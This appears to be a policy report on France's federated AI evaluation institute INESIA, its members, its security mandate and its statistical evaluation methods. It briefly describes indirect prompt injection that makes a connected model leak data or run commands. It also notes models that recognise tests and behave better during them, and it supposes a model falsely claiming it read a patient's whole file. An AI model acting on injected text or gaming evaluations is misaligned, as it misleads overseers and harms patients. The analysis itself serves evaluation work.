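1. **The ministry writes to the SGDSN or the DGE.** It might choose the SGDSN if it fears that a foreign state could steal the records, and the DGE if it mainly fears bad summaries. It could also skip INESIA and hire LNE directly.
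2. **The two offices decide whether to accept the request and which member should lead.** Then they have to find staff. Inria and LNE have other commitments, so this is partly a negotiation.
3. **The members divide the question.** ANSSI examines whether an attacker could extract records or manipulate the summaries. LNE measures how often the model leaves out something important, such as an allergy, or invents it. Inria helps if there is no good test for one of these failures, and PEReN writes software to run the tests on thousands of records.
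4. **They arrange access and payment.** Testing can begin at once if the model is already on sale as an online service. If the evaluators need to examine its internal workings, the developer has to agree, and every legal person involved has to sign. The ministry may also need a procurement contract with LNE, unless an exemption for dealings between public bodies applies.
5. **They combine the results.** LNE might find the summaries accurate while ANSSI finds that hidden text in one patient's file can make the model reveal another's. Someone must then decide whether the answer is "no" or "yes, with precautions". The SGDSN and the DGE would have to agree on the wording or send the ministry two opinions.
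6. **The ministry decides.** INESIA's answer is advice, and the ministry remains responsible for the deployment. Separate authorities enforce data protection law and the AI Act.

INESIA works best when its member institutes each take part of a question, because few institutes have specialists in both cyberattacks and measurement. Its main weakness is combining their findings into one answer. A single institute would also face the conflict between accuracy and security, but its director could settle it.

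### Is the federated form a good choice?

One advantage of this structure was speed, since the government could announce INESIA without recruiting anyone, finding premises or transferring staff. The delay in funding reduces this advantage, but a new agency that depended on France 2030 would have faced the same delay with no existing teams to work with in the meantime.

The argument from expertise is stronger. A separate institute would have needed people who can evaluate AI, and many of the obvious candidates already worked for LNE and Inria. Hiring them away would have weakened both bodies. In a federation, evaluators also keep access to the laboratories and colleagues they need. But INESIA starts with only the skills its members already have. If a test needs a virologist, one of the four members has to hire one or find a partner.

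Supporters of this form also point out that it avoids creating a fifth body with the same equipment as the four members. But it does not simplify the system that the auditors criticised, because all four continue as before and the SGDSN and the DGE have one more activity to coordinate.

INESIA has no single head, which is a weakness because nobody below the prime minister can answer for the whole institute. But joint leadership keeps either security or industrial policy from dominating, and the arrangement would be easy to improve without a new law. The SGDSN and the DGE could appoint a director with authority to choose tests and release results. They could also make one member the lead, as Institut Montaigne had proposed for LNE.

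Competing priorities are harder to deal with. The Sénat described 2026 as a pivotal year for ANSSI, with new missions, and ANSSI (2026) reports that threats to French information systems are growing more intense and more varied. ANSSI can hardly delay its response to an attack on a hospital to finish a model evaluation. PEReN is small, so if three of its roughly twenty specialists worked for INESIA, the regulators would lose about 15% of its capacity. The natural remedy is to pay for posts reserved for INESIA within its members, which is one reason the unspent €36 million matters so much.

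INESIA has little visibility because its members usually publish under their own names. A hospital that reads an ANSSI guide and an LNE test report may never learn that INESIA exists, and a developer may not know whom to approach. Joint publications would be an easy remedy, since they do not require INESIA to have legal personality. But the members would have to give up some of the credit, and each has its own reputation to maintain.

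The last objection concerns LNE, which sells tests and certificates to companies whose systems INESIA may have to judge. LNE could lose a customer over a harsh public result, and it could profit if INESIA's advice led more companies to seek certification. LNE belongs to the State and has no private shareholders, and accredited laboratories have to follow international rules on impartiality. These rules reduce the risk, but LNE still needs the income from its customers. Inria and PEReN, which do not sell certificates, could partly address the problem by checking LNE's work whenever it tests a customer's system. INESIA would also need to disclose in the published result that the company was a customer.

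## What "security" means in INESIA's mandate

The government founded INESIA with the aim of "guaranteeing national security in this field", in words that Campus France quoted from the announcement. LNE gives the institute two purposes, national security and public trust. Neither text defines security, and the word can cover four different problems:

- attacks on AI systems, as when someone tampers with a model's training data;
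- attacks made with AI, such as fraudulent emails that a model writes;
- wider threats to the nation, such as a foreign government's campaign of false news stories;
- harm from a model's own conduct, when nobody has attacked or misused it.

English speakers in the field usually use "safety" for preventing harm from a model's own behaviour and "security" for protecting against hostile people. ANSSI's work fits this narrower sense of security. Its web page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* divides the subject into the cybersecurity of AI, cybersecurity through AI (using AI for defence) and cybersecurity in the face of AI (defending against attackers who use it). None of these categories covers harm that a model causes by itself, which is natural for a cybersecurity agency, but an institute that evaluates AI can hardly ignore such harm.

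### Sécurité and sûreté

French also has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but they do not correspond neatly to "security" and "safety". In nuclear power, *sûreté* means the prevention of accidents, so France's nuclear safety regulator is called the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection. ASNR (2025) describes the regulator as a merger of the ASN and the IRSN, the two bodies Rignell had taken as a partial model for AI. In aviation the meanings are reversed, so searching bags for weapons is *sûreté* and preventing crashes is *sécurité*.

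French usage has not settled on *sûreté* or *sécurité* for AI "safety". The French edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025), uses *sûreté* in its title and *sécurité* in the line at the foot of the same page. The French government's strategy on information manipulation uses *sécurité* both when it cites the report and when it describes the Bletchley summit.

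Translators into English therefore have to guess whether "sécurité" means safety or security. In a single article, Campus France describes INESIA both as an institute for "the assessment of the security" of AI and as one for "the evaluation and safety of AI". It also writes that the members of the international network promote "security, inclusiveness and trust", while LNE's English text, probably translated from the same French sentence, has "safety, inclusivity and trust". INESIA's name could refer to safety, security or both, and only its missions and its place in government can show which its mandate covers.

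The British government chose the word "security" more deliberately. On 14 February 2025, two weeks after INESIA's launch, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The change was smaller than it looked, because Institut Montaigne had already described the British approach in early 2024 as centred on national security risks. France made no equivalent announcement and did not exclude bias or any other subject from INESIA's work.

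### Working under the defence secretariat

The SGDSN counts INESIA's roadmap among the major strategies it updated in 2025, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. The others are the national strategic review, which sets out France's defence and security policy, and the space and cybersecurity strategies. The SGDSN therefore sees INESIA as part of national security policy, whatever economic role the DGE expects it to play.

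One advantage of this position is that evaluators with security clearance can use classified information about how hostile states use AI to design tests. Researchers at Inria or engineers at LNE would need clearance to take part, so some of INESIA's work may be open to only part of its staff.

INESIA also has a direct link to cyber defence through ANSSI. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, told deputies on 30 April 2026 that the agency learns about threats by monitoring the state's networks, investigating attacks, and receiving information from the intelligence services, private companies and foreign partners (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). His testimony suggests that ANSSI can tell INESIA's other three members what real attackers are attempting.

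INESIA's security role is likely to reduce how much it publishes. French law on access to public documents exempts those whose release would harm national defence or state security. Secrecy is sensible for some tests, since a detailed account of how a model helped to plan an attack could help the next attacker, but secret results don't build public trust. ANSSI issues many guides and is one of the French administrations that release the most open-source software, which suggests that the SGDSN does not stop its services from publishing general advice. Publishing a serious weakness in a named model would be a harder decision.

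Strubel also told the deputies that ANSSI does not adjust its security judgments to promote French products. He compared this to aviation, where some officials oversee the safety of both Airbus and Boeing while others support Airbus, and he thought this separation was well founded. INESIA lacks this separation at the top because the DGE helps direct it.

INESIA also cannot impose security rules on anyone. On the day of Strubel's testimony, the prime minister announced a national authority for digital technology and AI that would set such rules for all ministries, according to another hearing at the Assemblée nationale. INESIA would therefore contribute to the security of the state's own AI systems by supplying evidence and methods.

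### ANSSI's analysis of attacks on AI systems

ANSSI has worked in most detail on attacks on AI systems. It led the risk analysis that INESIA's other members co-signed in their own names in February 2025, and published the French version as *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025). The 19 international partners, two of them Dutch, came from 18 countries. They included the British and German cybersecurity agencies and South Korea's intelligence service, but no American agency.

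The analysis is qualitative, so ANSSI and its partners did not attack any models or measure how often attacks succeed. They defined an AI system as software based on a model that has learned statistically from data, and they looked for weaknesses at every stage from data collection to everyday use. They also considered the suppliers of computing power, models and data, because an attacker can reach a well-protected organisation through a careless supplier. They excluded attacks made with AI, though they noted that AI already helps attackers write fraudulent messages and malicious code and search for software flaws.

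They sorted the attacks specific to AI into three families, for which ANSSI's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press release, gives examples:

| Attack | What the attacker does | ANSSI's example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters the training data or the model, so that it responds wrongly to all inputs or to a chosen one | A warehouse's video surveillance learns to treat anyone in clothes of a certain colour as harmless |
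| Extraction | Recovers confidential data, or the model's own parameters, from a trained system | A spy obtains a vaccine formula from a pharmaceutical company's system |
| Evasion | Alters an input, leaving the system itself intact | A criminal changes the details of a bank transfer so that a fraud detector accepts it |

ANSSI wrote in the press release that conventional attack methods, such as taking over a user's account or exploiting a flaw in ordinary software, were still the most credible. Poisoning the warehouse system would be particularly complex and would need extensive preparation.

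The first risk scenario in the analysis is an attack on the servers that host an AI system. Another is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a language model will read. If the model is connected to other systems, it may then reveal sensitive information or run harmful commands. The analysis also includes human failings, such as staff relying too much on automation or using public AI tools without their employer's approval.

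Most of the recommendations follow from these scenarios. Organisations should match a system's autonomy to the importance of its task and require human approval where necessary. They should list the suppliers of every component and data set, limit connections to other systems, and monitor the AI system continuously. The partners advised governments to fund research and develop security certification based on common standards. They also wanted cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes to define who is responsible for what. France had just made its cybersecurity agency a member of its institute, which makes cooperation easier but doesn't settle how the two bodies divide their responsibilities.

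### The crisis exercise at the summit

ANSSI then based a crisis exercise on the analysis, held on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. It organised the exercise with Campus Cyber, a centre near Paris where cybersecurity companies and public bodies work together. About 200 professionals of 20 nationalities from 70 companies took part, with 50 facilitators and observers.

The exercise was a discussion and involved no attacks on real systems. The organisers put AI specialists, cybersecurity experts and crisis managers together in each room. Two facilitators revealed the story in stages and asked the group what it would do. In the first part, opportunistic criminals exploited a flaw in an open-source model and stole data through an AI office assistant. In the second, a state poisoned video surveillance data at an airport to compromise a critical AI control system.

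ANSSI published the lessons in *AI & Cyber* in September 2025. The participants agreed that ordinary security practices, such as access controls and supplier checks, apply to AI systems too. They also recommended measures specific to AI, including penetration tests on models, protection of training data and monitoring for unexpected changes in a model's results. A company can usually repair conventional software with a small update after an attack, but retraining a model is expensive, so the participants suggested temporarily replacing a compromised model or adjusting some of its parameters. They also wanted developers to keep records of a model's reasoning so that investigators could work out what had gone wrong, and they advised organisations to prepare manual procedures for critical tasks.

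The report collects opinions and does not bind the participants or the organisers. A discussion among willing experts cannot show how well an airport would cope with a real attack. ANSSI's more lasting contribution may be the exercise kit, which it published in English so that any organisation could repeat the exercise.

### ANSSI's work in 2026

By 2026 ANSSI was paying more attention to attacks made with AI. In his April testimony, Strubel said that models were becoming better at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Defenders were already falling behind, with about 50,000 flaws becoming public each year and attackers exploiting a third of them on the day of publication.

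Strubel was more worried about AI systems that replace conventional software. He told the deputies that no existing method could give these systems comparable security guarantees, and that nobody had yet mastered certifying them. He called this a priority of INESIA's work. For Strubel, then, "security" in INESIA's programme meant that an AI system can itself be trusted to withstand attack.

In August 2026, La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported that ANSSI was receiving many requests to assess products that contain AI and had issued a tender for a second opinion on its planned method for future evaluations. Inria and LNE, fellow members of INESIA, could have given one, so ANSSI probably wanted a more independent reviewer or more capacity than they could spare. Asking for outside criticism before evaluating is good practice, but the tender suggests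 that ANSSI did not yet consider its method settled.

President Macron invited researchers, practitioners and business leaders to a meeting on the *sécurité* of AI at the Élysée on 9 November, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

On 4 December ANSSI issued an opinion on recent AI advances in mathematics and what they mean for cryptography. Three days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. The papers included a new attack on the "structured" lattices that three American standards use.

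ANSSI judged that the attack had no immediate practical effect. It would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, far more than the estimated 2²⁵⁶ electrons in the universe, and better attacks were already known. But the approach was new, and other researchers might improve on it. Anthropic's other results strengthened confidence in FrodoKEM, a standard that uses lattices without special structure.

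ANSSI therefore repeated its existing advice with more urgency. Organisations should combine established encryption with quantum-resistant encryption, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. They should also make sure they can change methods later, and move all sensitive systems to quantum-resistant encryption by the end of 2030.

The crisis exercise, the tender and the cryptography opinion were ANSSI's acts and should not count as INESIA's. A model's mathematical ability created the problem that the opinion addressed, but ANSSI's cryptographers could assess the published results without evaluating the model. ANSSI would have had to do this work even if INESIA did not exist.

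### Foreign information manipulation

VIGINUM, a separate SGDSN service that the government created in 2021, detects foreign digital interference. It is not a member of INESIA. A French decree sets four conditions for such interference: a foreign actor is involved; the claims are clearly false or misleading; their spread is deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated; and they threaten the nation's fundamental interests.

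INESIA's role in this field appears in the government's *Stratégie nationale de lutte contre les manipulations de l'information d'origine étrangère* (2026), which has 15 objectives for the years to 2030. Objective 7 is to strengthen France's capacity to evaluate the risks that AI poses in information manipulation. The government wants experts who can measure and anticipate how AI affects the reliability of public information, for example through fake videos, cloned voices and persuasive text that models produce cheaply in large quantities.

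Under the strategy, France should rely on INESIA's research and evaluation work, along with VIGINUM's operational knowledge. But the main new structure goes to VIGINUM, whose data team will become a "centre of excellence" on AI and information manipulation. The experts involved are to provide tools for fact-checkers and journalists, support the regulator of online platforms and produce independent risk evaluations. Oddly, the strategy lists PEReN, Inria and LNE separately from INESIA, although they are members of it. INESIA's role is therefore secondary, and much of it could go directly to its members.

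AI models need to be evaluated before they are used in an attack. In April 2026 the Haut-commissariat à la stratégie et au plan, the government's planning office, reported in *Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* that Russian actors had targeted several candidates in that year's municipal elections. It called VIGINUM, which finds interference campaigns once they have begun, essential but "only reactive". INESIA could measure in advance how easily a model produces convincing falsehoods in French, though this would not reveal who intended to use them.

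### Three hard cases

INESIA's mandate covers a case in which a model gives a novice workable instructions for a biological weapon, even though nobody has attacked the model and it has, in a narrow sense, performed well. This is because the government's list of missions includes analysing systemic risks to national security. LNE's version of the list replaces this mission with "securing advanced models", which covers the case if securing a model includes preventing its misuse. In practice, INESIA would have to find biologists outside its four members to judge whether the instructions would work.

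A model that deceives its user is harder to classify. If it tells a doctor that it has checked a patient's whole file when it has read only half, the case falls under INESIA's mission to evaluate performance and reliability. It falls under the national security mission only if an attacker caused the deception or a foreign state is using it against the public.

Strubel told the deputies that when an AI system behaves abnormally, it is often impossible to say for certain whether the cause is an attack or a fault in the model. INESIA would then have to study how the model behaved before it could decide whether the case was a security matter. This is a good practical reason not to limit the institute to hostile acts.

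Some harms to users are further from INESIA's missions, which do not mention mental health. A late 2026 report by CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital technology, examined flattery by chatbots, emotional attachment to them and the risks for minors. INESIA could test how often a model flatters its users as part of evaluating the model's reliability.

Suppose a benefits office uses an algorithm that wrongly rejects single mothers more often than other applicants. INESIA's authority to work on this problem comes mainly from its mission to support regulation, since the problem does not threaten national security and nobody has attacked the system. The AI Act classes AI systems that decide who is entitled to public benefits as high-risk and requires their developers to check the training data for bias. Inria expects INESIA to provide measurements and test protocols for all the obligations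 in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, including this one.

INESIA could therefore help a regulator test the algorithm for discrimination, but its mandate does not include handling an individual applicant's complaint or ordering anyone to stop using the system. If the algorithm only applies fixed rules that officials wrote, it may not count as AI under the Act, and the regulatory mission would not cover it.

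### Rights and loss of human control

An institute under the defence secretariat might focus on threats to the nation and neglect harms to individuals. Its managers have good reasons to study cyberattacks but fewer to look for discrimination in the state's own software. They might also overlook the risk that people lose control of a highly capable model, because this could happen without any enemy being involved.

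Inria replies that INESIA "does not address only the security challenges of AI" and will work on the whole range of systems that the AI Act regulates, not just the most advanced ones. The defence secretariat (SGDSN) also cannot set INESIA's priorities alone, because the DGE has a role too. This is a good answer to concerns about rights as far as the mandate goes. But INESIA's work on rights depends largely on its support for regulators, so regulators would have to request tests, and the SGDSN and the DGE would have to give those requests staff and time.

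The answer is weaker on loss of control. ANSSI warns in its risk analysis that people could become so dependent on AI that they could no longer take over if it failed. Participants in the crisis exercise also worried about losing control of critical functions. But in both cases, the cause is an organisation that automates too much, and the remedy is to limit the system's autonomy and make sure people can still intervene.

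Those limits would also help if a model acted against its operators' wishes, but they would not show whether the model was likely to try to evade them. To find that out, INESIA would have to give models opportunities to escape supervision under controlled conditions and record what they do. Its mission on reliability allows such tests, but none of its three missions explicitly requires them.

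## What the members measure, and how

Before INESIA's members can tell a ministry that a model is reliable, they have to define "reliable" in terms they can measure. Guillaume Avrin's *Artificial intelligence evaluation* (2023), an article in a French engineering reference work, treats this as a problem of metrology, the science of measurement. Avrin, who ran AI evaluation at LNE before he became the national AI coordinator, calls for shared principles and for numerical measurements that testers can repeat. He argues that tests should estimate a system's performance, its usefulness, its danger to people and property, and its effects on society and the environment.

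An evaluation in this sense has five parts. For a hospital that wants a language model to summarise patient records, they might be:

- a property, such as the model's tendency to leave out a patient's allergy;
- a test set, such as 400 fictional records that each mention an allergy, or a scenario if the system has to act and not just answer;
- a metric, here the share of summaries that omit the allergy;
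- an uncertainty, meaning the range in which the true rate probably lies, since 400 records are only a sample;
- a threshold, the highest rate the hospital will accept.

Evaluators can measure how often a model omits an allergy, but the threshold, meaning how many omissions a hospital should tolerate, is for the ministry or the law to decide. The evaluators' most important choice is which property to measure. In Inria's interview of early 2025, Karteek Alahari remarked that the Chinese model DeepSeek seemed fast and economical but erased information users had requested about the Tiananmen Square protests. A test of speed or grammar would not have detected this.

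### Evaluation, red teaming, audit and certification

These four activities overlap in practice, and a single project can include all of them, but they answer different questions.

| Activity | Question in the hospital example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How often does the model omit an allergy? | A rate with its uncertainty |
| Red teaming | Can someone who is trying to make the model fail succeed? | A list of attacks that worked |
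| Audit | Did the developer and the hospital follow the rules that apply to them? | Findings from documents, interviews and sometimes tests |
| Certification | Does the product or process meet a published standard? | A certificate, usually for a limited period |

A red team that finds 12 ways to make the model fail has shown that those failures are possible, which may be all that a security agency needs to know. It has not measured how often the model fails, because it went looking for weak points. LNE's certificate for AI covers how a company develops its systems, so a certified company can still produce a model that omits too many allergies.

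### Comparing two models on 400 prompts

Suppose that LNE gives model A 400 prompts, each with one fictional record, and that the model omits the allergy 12 times. The failure rate p is 12/400, or 3%. Another 400 records would probably give a slightly different figure, so LNE should report a range as well. A common choice for low rates is the 95% Wilson interval:

limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

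Here n is 400, the number of prompts, and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%.

If the hospital's threshold is 5%, model A has not clearly met it, even though its measured rate is well below 5%. With 11 failures, the upper limit would have been 4.9% and the model would have passed. The hospital should therefore decide before the test whether the measured rate or the upper limit must be below the threshold.

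Model B fails 20 of 400 prompts, or 5%, with an interval from 3.3% to 7.6%. It looks worse than A. To check whether chance could explain the gap, LNE can divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error, using the combined failure rate q = 32/800 = 4%:

z = (0.05 − 0.03) / √(q(1 − q) × 2/400) = 0.02 / 0.0139 ≈ 1.44

By convention, testers call a difference statistically significant only if z reaches 1.96. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, so the difference is not significant and LNE should not announce that A is safer. It shouldn't announce that they are equal either, because if the true rates were 3% and 5%, a test of this size would detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

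With the same two rates, z would reach 1.96 at about 740 prompts per model. But a test planned at that size would still miss a real difference of two points about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, LNE would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95] / (0.05 − 0.03)² ≈ 1,500 prompts per model

Much of the work in a good evaluation is preparing the data. If a doctor took 20 minutes to write and check each record, 1,500 records would take 500 hours.

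LNE could save some of this work by giving both models the same records and comparing the results record by record. The comparison uses only the records that one model fails and the other passes. If b is the number that only A fails and c the number that only B fails, then z = (c − b)/√(b + c). Suppose A fails 12 records and B fails 20. In the worst case, they never fail the same record, so b is 12, c is 20 and z is 1.41. If B fails the 12 records that A fails and eight others, b is 0, c is 8 and z is 2.83, which separates the models clearly. Because the same totals can support different conclusions, a published report should include the result for each record where confidentiality allows.

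These formulas treat the prompts as independent, but evaluators often write a few scenarios and rephrase each one several times. If the 400 prompts were 100 scenarios in four versions each, and the correlation between versions were 0.5, they would contain only as much information as 160 independent prompts. Model A's interval would widen to 1.3–6.9%.

A larger sample also can't correct a faulty scoring method. Suppose the true failure rate is 3%, and an automatic grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly marks 2% of good summaries as bad. It will report a failure rate of about 4.6%, however many summaries it grades. LNE would have to check a sample by hand to detect this error.

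Rare and severe failures are the hardest to measure this way. If a model passes all of n independent tests, a rough upper limit on its failure rate is 3/n. Passing 400 tests therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.75%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. For a danger such as help with a weapon, they can learn more from red teaming and from studying the model's knowledge.

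### What LNE's experience offers

LNE reported 1,500 evaluations, an average of about 100 a year. Its AI evaluation team was small, so many of these were probably short tests of systems built for one task, or of several systems on the same test set.

LNE calls a test of several systems together a campaign. *Evaluation campaigns* (Avrin, 2023), a chapter that draws on LNE's experience of organising them, defines a benchmarking campaign as a comparison, "at a given time and place", of AI systems that automate a specific task. A typical campaign starts with an agreement on the task and the metric. The organiser then collects data that participants have not seen, and experts add the correct answers. All participants run a fixed version of their system on the same data, and the organiser scores the results. LNE also teaches its method to outsiders in a seven-hour course that it created in 2020.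 According to the course description, *Intelligence artificielle*, participants learn what makes AI systems hard to evaluate, how to apply the method and which standards and rules are relevant.

Speech recognition shows both the strength and the limits of this approach. The usual metric is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Any laboratory can calculate it and get the same answer. But if a doctor says "the patient is not allergic to penicillin", a system that drops "not" makes one error in seven words, a rate of 14%. A system that writes "a patient" instead of "the patient" gets the same rate, although its mistake is harmless and the first is dangerous. So even for a simple task, the evaluator has to ask which errors matter.

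Robots need a different kind of facility. Avrin lists physical and virtual test environments among the tools of AI evaluation. In a simulator, engineers can test a robot in thousands of situations, including ones that would endanger people in real life. They then repeat some of the tests with the real robot, because the simulated results are useful only if it behaves in much the same way.

Much of this carries over to general models, where evaluators still need unseen data, fixed conditions and a statement of uncertainty. The correct answer is harder to define, though, because a patient record has many acceptable summaries, whereas a recording has one correct transcript, or nearly so. LNE can ask doctors to grade the summaries, which is expensive and produces disagreements, or use another language model, which adds that model's errors.

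General models also have no fixed set of tasks from which to draw a fair sample, so the average score depends heavily on which tasks the evaluators include. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a report on joint tests by several countries, two models scored above 90% in French against one kind of malicious prompt but 20% against another. A test set with equal numbers of each would average about 55%, and one with nine times as many of the easier kind about 83%. LNE should therefore publish separate scores for each kind of task, and a ministry should be wary of any single figure for a general model's safety.

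Developers can also change an online model without changing its name, whereas a speech recogniser on LNE's own computers stays the same until someone replaces it. An evaluation of an online model therefore covers the model as it was on the test date, and a hospital that relies on the evaluation has to know whether it is still using the same version.

### Inria's French-language leaderboard

Inria's contribution to the Paris summit included plans for a public leaderboard ranking AI models by their test results. Its partners were Hugging Face (an American company that hosts AI models and data sets online), GENCI (the public company that provides French researchers with supercomputing), LNE and the national AI coordinator's office. Inria said the leaderboard would use new benchmarks in French, including one with questions from the baccalaureate, the national exam at the end of secondary school.

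This work was useful because developers test their models mainly in English, and a translated English test does not measure knowledge of French law or literature. Using the baccalaureate also helps because French people know what a good mark means.

Past examination papers are easy to find online, often with answers. Developers train models on huge quantities of web text, so a model may have memorised part of the test. This problem is called contamination. If a model has memorised a share m of the questions and can solve a share s of the others, its score will be m + (1 − m) × s. For example, a model that can solve 60% of new questions but has memorised 30% of the test will score 72%.

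Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on old tests with its scores on a test released after it was trained. A large drop suggests contamination, though the new test could be harder. Evaluators can also keep some questions secret. That works well when they run the model on their own machines, but with an online service they have to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle keep them. The recurring campaign that LNE and Inria planned in May 2024 would therefore need new questions each time, along with a few old ones kept secret so that the organisers could tell whether the models had improved or the test had become easier.

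A leaderboard also has the sampling problem described above. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 70% has an uncertainty of about nine points in either direction. Ranking a model with 72% above one with 69% would mostly reflect luck unless the test were much longer. Essays add another problem because two qualified examiners can give the same philosophy paper different marks.

### Human preferences and models that recognise tests

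The French government also runs an "arena" for language models, described in *compar:IA* (2026), which collects French-language prompts from the public and users' preferences between models' answers. The data is published under an open licence and appears to be among the largest collections of its kind in French. Since November 2025 the government has also adapted the platform to other languages.

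In an arena, a user typically sees answers from two models and chooses the better one. Analysts can turn many such choices into a ranking by giving each model a strength, where the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 1 three times out of four. This method works without a known correct answer, which makes it attractive for open-ended tasks, but it measures what users like. A confident, well-written summary of a patient's record that omits an allergy may beat a clumsy one that includes it, especially if the user has not read the record.

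The prompts may be more valuable to INESIA than the rankings, because they could make tests look more like ordinary use. Frontier models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and some have written so in their reasoning. This is a serious problem for tests of harmful behaviour, since a model might behave better during the test than afterwards. It hardly matters for mathematics tests, where a model's best effort is a useful result.

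Suppose a model fails on 5% of real requests but recognises 60% of test prompts as tests, and never fails on those. Evaluators will measure a failure rate of 2%. A larger test set would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5%. Evaluators could reduce the error by removing signs of a test, such as unnaturally tidy prompts, and by comparing the results with the model's behaviour after deployment.

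Public prompts are only a partial solution. Visitors to an arena know that they are comparing models, which may change what they write. The government removes conversations in which it detects personal data, which protects users but also removes many of the exchanges closest to a hospital's work. It publishes the rest, so developers can train on them. Using public data to make a test more realistic therefore increases the risk of contamination, and evaluators might do better to write new, unpublished prompts based on the public ones.

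### Studies for regulators

Inria also studies the algorithms of online platforms. Since 2020, Benoît Rottembourg's RegalIA project has developed software and data to detect how companies such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. Inria reports that the project works with PEReN and that public authorities, including the Cour des comptes, have asked for its expertise.

Someone outside the company can study such an algorithm by changing one thing at a time. An investigator might search for the same hotel room on the same date from two types of phone and compare the prices. A single difference could be due to chance, so the investigator must repeat the search many times and apply the same statistics as for models A and B. The method also works well on language models. To look for discrimination, an evaluator can send a model two job applications that differ only in the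 applicant's name.

PEReN studied the environmental effects of AI in *Etude IA & Environnement*, a technical report produced as part of its 2025 work programme and its partnership with Arcep, the telecommunications regulator. Arcep asked for the report to be published. It assesses the environmental impact of digital technology in France every year, and generative AI has become too common to leave out. According to PEReN, a quarter of French adults use generative AI daily and three quarters at least once a week. PEReN did the work with computing time at IDRIS, a national supercomputing centre.

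The energy measured per request depends on the test conditions, even though energy looks easier to measure than reliability because engineers can connect a meter. A processor that draws 700 watts for ten seconds uses about 1.9 watt-hours. That is the energy per request if it answers only one in that time, but the figure falls to about 0.1 watt-hours if it answers 20 at once. The length of the answer and the type of processor also affect the result. A regulator can compare two companies' figures only if both used the same conditions, and outsiders usually can't measure a commercial service's energy use directly.

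PEReN also collaborated on Arcep's *IA générative* (2026), a report on what happens to the open internet if people reach it mainly through AI services. Arcep examined the effects on users' freedom of choice, the richness of online content and companies' ability to innovate. These are properties of a market, so no test of a single model could measure them.

### Agents and their tools

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a database. The hospital's model would become an agent if it could search the records itself and book appointments. LNE would then have to evaluate the model together with its tools, instructions and permissions, because a change in any of them can change the result.

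Small improvements can have large effects. An agent with a 2% chance of error at each of 20 independent steps completes the task without error 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). If a better search tool halves the error rate, the same model succeeds 82% of the time. The language of the task can matter too. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model passed 60% of the agent tests in English and 51% in French, while another passed 24% in English and 35% in French. An evaluation in English would therefore have been a poor guide to either model's performance in French.

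An evaluator also has to look at how the agent reached its result. An agent might book the right appointment after opening records it had no permission to read. A test that checked only the booking would count this as a success, so LNE would need a complete log of the agent's actions and rules for scoring them.

LNE's experience with robots may be more useful for this work than its experience with speech or images. Like an agent, a robot acts over many steps, and its performance depends on its equipment and surroundings. A simulated hospital with invented patients would let evaluators test an agent safely, though the agent might detect the simulation. A test in a working hospital would be more realistic, but the agent's mistakes could harm someone. LNE could start in simulation and move to limited, supervised trials, as engineers do with robots.

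### The research programme of September 2026

Little of the work described so far carries INESIA's name. LNE presents its evaluations as its own, and PEReN worked on its environmental study with Arcep. Inria said it was contributing the French leaderboard through INESIA, although several of the leaderboard's partners are not INESIA members. The French parts of the two international test reports appear under the name "France AISI", which presumably means INESIA.

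The members' clearest joint commitment is to research. In early 2025 Fabien Le Voyer of Inria said that one of INESIA's missions would be to consolidate a research programme led by Inria and involve the whole French scientific community in AI evaluation. Researchers from universities and other organisations had already helped to design the programme. Inria announced it on 22 September 2026 under the name "Évaluation de l'IA", with €13.5 million in funding. It is part of the France 2030 investment plan. According to LaLIST, it covers the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems.

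The programme has the same name as the one in LNE and Inria's agreement of May 2024, and it matches the role that Le Voyer described for Inria within INESIA. It is therefore very probably INESIA's research arm in practice, even though the money comes through Inria's programme agency. Its work may include the research planned in the agreement, on security risks and ways of testing general-purpose models. The programme launched 28 months after the agreement.

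If the money had to last five years, it would come to €2.7 million a year, enough for about 22 researchers at the €120,000 a post assumed earlier, with nothing left for computing. A group of that size could make real progress on contamination, test recognition or the evaluation of agents. But it could not also test every important new model because, as Alahari pointed out, new ones come out every month. LNE or another member would have to turn the researchers' methods into routine tests, with staff and money of its own.

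## The international network and access to frontier models

INESIA now represents France in an international network of government AI institutes. Membership gives it partners for developing tests but does not oblige any company to supply a model. This became a serious limit in 2026, when the United States restricted foreign access to some of the most capable models.

### The network and its new name

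The network grew out of a statement on cooperation in AI safety science that governments released at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

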